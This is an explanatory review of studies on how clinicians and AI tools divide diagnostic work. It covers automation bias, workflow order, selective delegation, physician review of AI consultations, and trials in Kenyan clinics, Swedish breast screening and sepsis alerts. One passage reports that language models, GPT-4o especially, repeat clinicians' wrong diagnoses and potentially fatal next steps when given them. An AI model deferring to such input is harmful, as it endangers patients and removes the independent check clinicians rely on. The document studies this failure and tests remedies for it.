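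Explanations may also help little more than telling users how well the AI performs. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants used AI advice to diagnose throat infections. One group saw how well the AI performed, another saw how much each symptom had contributed to its advice, and a third saw similar cases. All three groups caught about 60% of infections.

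The main evidence on the other side is an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis. The list produced no significant improvement.

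In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw an LLM's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, no better than the 25% to 31% among those who saw a diagnosis without reasoning. They followed right diagnoses slightly more often. These figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the LLM's mistakes. Radiologists were also about as likely to follow a right diagnosis when the reasoning behind it was faulty (94%) as when it was sound (91%), so they may not have been checking the steps very closely.

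GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis (80% of cases compared with 75%). The advantage of reasoning remained after statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, but that excluded the cases where the LLM's help made the biggest difference.

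The ranked list was much worse at preventing over-reliance. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. This is surprising, because doctors are taught to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. The benefit may come from making the list themselves.

### When a model looks things up

An LLM can also use other software to search the literature, analyse an image or calculate a risk score, and show the doctor what it did. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without such tools. In one case, a young woman had a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With them, it found a guideline warning against adenosine in people with asthma and correctly recommended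 verapamil instead.

Three physicians ranked the final answers to 315 cases from both versions and from an older model, GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted if a physician ranked it first. Over-reliance was the share of a model's wrong answers that physicians trusted, and aversion was the share of its right answers that they did not:

| | Over-reliance | Aversion |
|---|---|---|
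| With tools | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| Without tools | 27.4% | 52.9% |

The difference in over-reliance is small enough to be due to chance. The difference in aversion is large but hard to interpret, because physicians ranked the answers rather than acting on them. They had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, and a right answer counted as distrusted if they ranked another right answer above it. Some of the 52.9% may be cases where the version with tools was also right and gave a better explanation.

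When physicians in the study preferred the reasoning of the version with tools, the most common reason was that it cited literature or guidelines. Such citations also accompanied false reliance among the dermatologists. Yan and colleagues say that transparency alone does not remove this risk.

### Experience, confidence and AI training

Experience seems to protect clinicians from wrong advice. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of cases correctly when the suggestion was wrong, more than twice the percentage for inexperienced radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that more advanced training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, but the sample is too small to rely on that exact figure.

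Automation bias affected clinicians at every level of expertise in a study of knee-ligament injuries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, in which Wang and colleagues had 40 clinicians assess 200 cases with and without AI. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or fewer than two in every hundred answers. This conflicts with the mammogram finding less than it seems to, because experience can reduce a bias without removing it, as it did there.

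However, Ammeling and colleagues report that people who are more confident in their own judgment seek less advice and give it less weight, and that longer tenure can increase confidence. An experienced doctor might therefore resist more wrong advice but also reject more right advice, raising *r* and lowering *a*. This could partly explain why years of experience did not predict which radiologists gained from AI in the chest X-ray experiment, though nobody has shown that the two effects cancel out.

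The evidence on AI training is less reassuring than one might expect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

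About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises research for doctors. Those given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors given flawed advice were also less likely to have the correct leading diagnosis, by 18 percentage points. These averages include the three cases without planted errors, so the effect on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large.

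Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias. But correct advice probably helped the first group, and the second group didn't get it on three cases, which may explain some of the gap. The study had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from wrong advice misleading doctors who would otherwise have been right. Other studies do show this kind of harm, including one by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians were less accurate with biased advice than on their own.

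The trial also had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether training reduced over-reliance, only that it did not eliminate it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from LLMs when they also receive AI training. Both findings could be true if training mainly teaches doctors to get more out of good advice. Trained doctors may still need help with individual answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and planted errors. Those who saw accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's recommendations scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

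## How should the work be divided between clinician and AI?

A hospital can have the clinician and the AI work on every case together, or it can give some cases to the clinician and others to the AI. When both work on every case, which one goes first seems to matter little. Dividing the cases looks more promising for accuracy and time, but the most thorough test so far used members of the public instead of clinicians.

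### Who goes first

In an AI-first workflow, the clinician reads the AI's diagnoses and suggested tests before forming a view. This gives the clinician ideas from the start but may encourage them to rely on the AI too much. In an AI-second workflow, the clinician writes down an answer before seeing the AI's, then keeps or changes their own. This preserves the clinician's independent judgment but may encourage them to rely on the AI too little.

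*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to get the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with detailed instructions. It listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, then produced a synthesis showing which diagnoses came from the physician, the AI or both, with the evidence for and against each one. Physicians in the AI-second group saw the synthesis straight after the AI's answer, while those in the AI-first group could choose whether to see it. Both groups could then discuss the case with the AI before giving a final answer.

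| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | not reported |
| AI-second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI-first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not reported |

The three-point gap between the workflows could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient. The difference was statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from 1.1% to 16%, so the true advantage could be trivial.

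The 75% is the AI-second physicians' score on their first answers, before they saw the AI's, rather than the score of a third group, so some of their improvement to 82% may come from taking a second look at the case. This doesn't affect the AI-first group's 85%, because those were different physicians.

The 2026 version and the earlier preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), both give two figures for the AI-alone score, 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The 90% is probably the median, which is 89.5% in the 2026 version's discussion section. The 87% is an average, like the physicians' scores, so it is the better figure to compare with theirs. It comes from only 30 AI answers, and neither workflow's score differed significantly from it.

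Physicians gained more from the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial than in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring. Everett and colleagues credit the structured workflow, since the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but their physicians also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

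The structured workflow probably takes longer. Physicians with GPT-4 in the 2024 trial averaged 519 seconds per case, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, two to three minutes less than in either of the newer workflows. AI-second was the slower of the two, by 57 seconds. The gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when Everett and colleagues excluded six AI-second physicians who had not followed the instructions.

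Other evidence suggests that having clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice protects their correct answers but leaves much of the AI's correct advice unused. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestions. Clinicians with the AI's help had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without it, but GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. According to Qian, the review of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case on to the other.

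### Keeping the two opinions independent

Everett and colleagues wanted the AI to assess each case independently in both workflows. In the AI-second group, physicians pasted their answers into the system together with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers. The researchers later checked a sample of 58 cases and found that the AI's own list included all three of a physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it had not received them and 48% of the time when it had. Complete overlap in next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

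This drift removes the disagreements that help clinicians catch errors. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the AI alone was right in 18 cases, and both were wrong in 2. Suppose the AI is given the clinician's answers first and repeats the wrong one in 6 of those 18 cases. Both are now wrong in 8 cases, and the best possible score falls from 98 to 92. In those 6 cases, the AI's agreement would probably also make the clinician more confident in the wrong answer.

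Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how clinicians' input affects AI diagnoses in 21 versions of eight models, using 61 published cases. When a model was given an expert's list of diagnoses, its own list was 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the right one, though some of that gain came from repeating the expert's list. When it was given a list that lacked the right diagnosis, its own list was 5.4 points less likely to include it. The effects varied widely between models. After a misleading list, GPT-4o was 29.8 points less likely to include the right diagnosis, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

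Some of the misleading input also contained dangerous advice. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11.1% for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. Lopez and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy in the three models they tried by telling the model that the clinician was unsure. They also cut the average repetition of potentially fatal advice from 32.1% to 5.3% by running a model 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs.

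A simpler remedy would be to give the AI only the case, store its answer, and reveal it once the clinician has given theirs. This would prevent the AI from copying the clinician's answer at first, but the AI could still drift toward that answer when it writes the synthesis or discusses the case.

Software can also combine the clinician's and the AI's independent opinions by formula, so that the clinician doesn't have to weigh them. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a test on 100 cases, half of which lacked the band of tissue that joins the two sides of the brain. The researchers averaged the AI's probability with the clinician's confidence, giving the AI 70% of the weight for junior clinicians and 50% for senior ones. Senior clinicians were right 96.8% of the time alone and 98.1% with the AI. The AI alone was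 right about 97% of the time, so adding a senior clinician's opinion improved on it by only about one case in a hundred. A formula avoids the mistakes that radiologists made in weighing the AI's evidence, but it can produce an answer that the clinician does not believe.

### Making clinicians commit first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing software so that people have to think before they can rely on its advice. One way is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as in an AI-second workflow. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) cites a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reported that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. That paper was a study of human-computer interaction, not a clinical trial.

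In two studies, physicians sometimes followed wrong AI advice even after committing to their own answer first. All the physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, yet they gave up a right answer about a third of the time when the AI was wrong. Among the physicians who answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues, seeing the AI's answer improved the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases but made them worse in 12.

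Neither study measured how often physicians would have followed the same wrong advice without committing first, so committing first may still have prevented some errors. It takes up to a minute and a half per case, judging by the Everett trial. It also does nothing to reduce under-reliance, which was the bigger problem among the dermatology physicians.

### Showing advice only when the clinician is unsure

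A clinician who already knows the answer gains little from advice and may lose time reading it. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, has proposed a workflow that takes this into account, summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026). The clinician reads the case and says how confident they are, and the software shows or withholds the advice depending on the clinician's confidence and the AI's. The best time to show it is when the clinician is unsure and the AI is confident. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, the AI's help reduced error by 10 percentage points in such cases.

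That figure comes from radiologists who saw the AI's prediction regardless of how confident they were. It suggests the workflow could help, but a hospital would still need to test it, because clinicians might report their confidence differently once they knew it determined whether they got advice. The workflow also can't help a clinician who is confident and wrong, because the software would withhold advice that might have corrected them.

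### Letting the AI settle the clear cases

*Selective delegation* uses the AI's confidence to determine whether the AI or a clinician decides each case. The AI estimates the probability that a patient has a condition, and the hospital sets two thresholds. The software records the condition as absent if the probability is below the lower threshold and as present if it is above the upper one. A clinician decides the cases in between. The probabilities need to be *calibrated*, so that, for example, 30% of the patients given a 30% probability have the condition.

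Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia, and that the AI gives each of them one of three probabilities:

| AI's probability of pneumonia | Patients | Right if the AI decides | Right if a clinician decides after seeing the AI's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 570 | 540 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 225 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 810 | 845 |

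With thresholds at 20% and 80%, the AI decides 700 cases and the clinician decides the other 300. Together they get 570 + 225 + 90 = 885 right, which is 75 more than the AI alone and 40 more than a clinician who sees the AI's probability every time. The clinician also reads fewer than a third of the X-rays.

The AI should decide a case alone if it is more likely to be right than a clinician who has seen its predicted probability. A clinician who used that probability perfectly would do at least as well as the AI, since they could always copy its answer. Letting the AI decide alone therefore improves accuracy only because clinicians don't make the best use of its confident predictions, though it would save time either way.

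This rule treats all errors as equally bad. Of the 600 patients at 5%, 30 have pneumonia, and the AI misses all of them. Suppose the clinician would miss 10 but would raise 50 false alarms. The AI makes 30 errors and the clinician 60, but the clinician does less harm if a missed pneumonia is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. In that case, the hospital should move the lower threshold below 5%, so that a clinician reads those X-rays too.

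Computer scientists including Raghu and colleagues (2019) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) have studied which cases an algorithm should pass to a person. Wilder and colleagues (2020) trained a model to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. According to Everett and colleagues, Wilder's team made the model most effective where pathologists were weakest, and it learned when to pass a case to them.

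Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that much of this earlier work ignored how people change their beliefs and effort depending on which cases they receive. They developed a method that accounts for this and tested it on fact-checking. First, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true after seeing a probability from GPT-4o. The researchers used these judgments to estimate *V*(*x*), the chance that a person is right when the AI's probability is *x*. The AI's own chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. When the AI's probability was 50%, the AI was right half the time and people were right 62% of the time. The AI did better than people below 33% and above 69%, so these became the thresholds.

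A new group of about 2,000 people then tried five designs. The times below are averages over all statements, counting those the AI settled as zero time.

| Who decided | What people saw | Accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No prediction for the statement | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
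| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No prediction for the statement | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Delegation raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and more than halved the time people spent, compared with showing them the AI's probability on every case. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than leaving every case to the AI. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases. Once the AI had settled the clear ones, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

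Clinicians may behave differently from people who check statements online for a small bonus. The method also assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI rely on overlapping evidence. The overlap was small in the fact-checking experiment, and the method's predictions were accurate to within 1.6 points. A radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray share much more evidence, so a hospital should test any thresholds on its own clinicians.

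The thresholds would also need to change as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best division would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. In fact-checking, the AI may already have the relevant information, so this result may not hold where a clinician can examine the patient. The law may also not allow an AI to settle a diagnosis alone. Researchers have tested other ways of dividing cases in live mammography screening.

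### Showing how sure the AI is

A hospital that wants clinicians to decide every case can still show them how confident the AI is. In the fact-checking experiment, this raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3% and saved about four seconds per statement. Three levels of confidence worked as well as an exact probability, and a busy clinician would probably find them easier to read. Agarwal and colleagues call this a stoplight design, but they showed the levels as percentages and did not test red, yellow and green labels.

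People also put in less effort when the AI expresses high confidence. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI expressed certainty than when it gave a probability of 50%. This is sensible if the AI's confidence is justified, but it means people check its confident mistakes least. In this experiment, the reduced effort had only a small effect on the quality of people's own evidence.

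Overconfidence was a bigger problem. When participants said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people used the AI too little mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much, rather than because they distrusted the AI. The chest X-ray experiment suggested the opposite cause, that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's prediction. Showing the AI's confidence may therefore help radiologists more than people whose main problem is overconfidence. Those people might benefit more from seeing how often they are wrong.

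The closest clinical evidence, the trial that put accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's recommendations, is encouraging.

### Approving the AI's work afterwards

A physician can also leave the patient interview to an AI and review the result later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with g-AMIE, a Google system built on the LLM Gemini 2.0 Flash.

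g-AMIE questions the patient by text until it has enough information to propose a diagnosis and plan. A separate component checks each message and removes any medical advice specific to that patient. g-AMIE then writes a note covering the patient's account, the findings, its assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads the note and the draft message alongside the full transcript, and can edit both. The patient receives no diagnosis until the physician either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

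The researchers used 60 simulated cases, with actors as patients, to compare g-AMIE with two groups: nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and primary care physicians with under five years' experience. Neither g-AMIE nor the clinicians were allowed to give advice, and more experienced physicians reviewed all of their work. g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the decisions after review were also better. Physicians spent less time reviewing its work than physicians in earlier research had spent on whole consultations, but a comparison within the same trial would be stronger evidence.

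Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not reproduce existing practice and probably underestimates how well clinicians perform. Physicians don't normally interview patients while barred from giving advice. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the physicians on many measures, perhaps because they were more familiar with this kind of interview.

Reviewing afterwards carries the same risk as an AI-first workflow, because the physician reads the AI's conclusion before forming their own. The physician can check the note against what the patient said in the transcript, but the transcript has no answers to questions the AI never asked. Omissions in the note are also easy to miss. One of g-AMIE's notes did not mention that the patient might need hospital care.

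A physician who gets the AI's help during the consultation can still ask the patient another question. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with such help had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment. But this takes up the physician's time for the whole consultation. Reviewing the transcript and the AI's draft afterwards is meant to save that time, though a physician who saves the most time by approving every draft after a glance also catches the fewest errors.

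## What happens to patients and to clinicians' skills in routine use?

In routine care, clinicians using AI tools have made fewer errors and found more cancers, but there is much less evidence that their patients end up healthier. The effect on clinicians' skills is even less certain, because few researchers have tested what clinicians can do when the tool is taken away.

### A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

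Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often have no senior colleague to ask.

Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. When an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record to GPT-4o without the patient's name. The model checks for problems and returns one of three signals. Green means it found no concerns. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and the officer has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing. The officer never has to change a decision. This is an AI-second workflow, because the tool comments on what the officer has already written.

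In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians who did not know which officers had the tool judged each case.

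Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

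The officers' records did improve. When experts reviewed 2,000 of them, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a better plan on paper does not always mean better care for the patient. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in several decisions, including whether officers used antibiotics correctly and diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

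The tool cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Why a rare outcome needs so many patients

A trial can detect an effect only if the effect is larger than the differences chance produces. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, a group of 4,650 should have about 93 failures, but the number could easily be 75 or 110 by chance. A tool that halved the failure rate would prevent about 46 failures, enough to detect, but one that cut the rate by an eighth would prevent only about 12, too few to distinguish from chance.

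Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. The trial's planners also multiplied their number by 1.5, because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes. With that allowance, the formula gives these totals for the two groups together:

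| Failure rate with the tool, if it is 2% without | Failures prevented per 1,000 patients | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6,900 |
| 1.5% | 5 | 32,400 |
| 1.75% | 2.5 | 139,000 |

The trial's adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Confirming an effect of that size would have required more than three times as many patients. Hospital admission and death matter more to patients but are rarer still, affecting only 31 people in the trial. Simulations for the trial team suggested that detecting a modest effect on these events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

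The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit, but it provides little evidence for or against a small one. A small benefit could still justify using a tool that costs 4 cents.

### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer treatment failures

An earlier study at Penda had more encouraging results. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared officers with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 records. After a month to get used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

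OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and employed several co-authors. The physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. They also saw only the records, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from officers writing down things they would have done anyway.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not respond.

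The tool can reduce errors without much change in the rate of treatment failure, because most errors do no visible harm within two weeks. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In the later trial, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients.

Suppose treatment errors caused all of those failures, and the tool prevented dangerous and harmless errors equally well. Preventing 13% of the errors would then reduce the failure rate from 2% to about 1.75%, and detecting that reduction would take about 139,000 patients. The true effect could be smaller, because some patients get worse even with the right treatment. It could be larger if the tool is better at catching dangerous errors than harmless ones, and the red alerts are meant to catch dangerous errors.

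Many primary care patients would also recover with any treatment or none, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If a sore throat clears up in a week, a better diagnosis can spare the patient an unnecessary drug but can't speed up recovery much.

Whether patients seek care elsewhere after a visit can be a misleading measure of the quality of their care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably wanted a drug they did not need. If an officer rightly follows the tool's advice and refuses an antibiotic, the patient may be dissatisfied and go to another clinic.

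### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to choose which mammograms needed a second reader. This is a limited form of selective delegation, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes screening in which the software Transpara gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, the radiologists were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

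The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start (AI-first) but were told to reveal the marks only at the end of their own reading (AI-second).

Reading 90% of the mammograms once and 10% twice takes 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer readings. The actual reduction was 44.2%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January 2026, including its main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group.

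| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Hernström and colleagues found that radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers with little more than half the readings and almost no change in the false-positive rate. This is the best evidence so far that dividing cases by an AI's score can work in practice.

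Lund University announced a 12% reduction in interval cancers with AI-supported screening, but the reduction could be due to chance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have come to light before the next screening. Some would have been found then at a later stage, so finding them early may well have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and the women had treatment they did not need. The higher sensitivity doesn't show how many cancers were of each kind, because both count as successes.

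The additional cancers were of fairly reassuring types. Most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. But the trial covered only one round of screening, according to AJMC, a US healthcare publication, and it has not shown whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. It also tested only one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening anyway, according to Lund University.

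### Two sepsis alerts

Hospitals had used AI to warn of sepsis for years before these trials, with very different results. The Epic Sepsis Model came with one of the most widely used hospital record systems in the United States. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold tested, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays, and about one alarm in eight was correct. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

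Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later found that even this modest accuracy came partly from predictions made after clinicians had already recognised the illness. When they excluded those predictions, the model did about as well as guessing. Even an accurate alarm is useless if the doctor is already treating the patient. These results describe the original version of the model, which Epic has since revised.

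The more encouraging example is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours. But the study compared fast and slow responses to the alert and did not compare hospitals with and without the system. Wards that respond quickly may also be better staffed, and doctors may respond fastest to patients whose sepsis is easiest to recognise and treat.

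A randomised trial has since provided stronger evidence for sepsis alerts in general. Arabi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, switched on an alert at randomly chosen times across 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert, after adjustment. The alert used no machine learning. It went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. A hospital considering a more complicated model should therefore ask whether the model does better than a simple rule that staff act on.

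### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many, especially when most are false or unimportant. It is a form of under-reliance, though it can be reasonable to ignore a source that is usually wrong. But clinicians then also miss the alerts that matter, such as the roughly one in eight of the Epic model's sepsis alarms that were correct.

Penda had several problems with alerts while developing AI Consult. Early versions raised red alerts whenever clinical officers left out parts of the patient's history. The omissions were real, but officers didn't have time to record everything the model checked for, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger the next check before the officer had finished typing, which produced another red alert. Penda also added a green tick because officers who saw nothing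 on the screen were waiting in case an alert appeared.

Better alerts alone did little to change what officers did. Korom and colleagues measured how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved, including for officers without the tool, whose records the software checked silently. At first, the rate was 35–40% whether or not officers saw the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, arranged coaching by colleagues, and told each officer how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

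Coaching of this kind can reduce under-reliance but may also encourage over-reliance. An officer whose manager tracks unresolved alerts has a reason to follow incorrect alerts too. One officer complained of red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who were vomiting and could not keep tablets down. An officer could clear such an alert by prescribing tablets, which would be worse for the patient.

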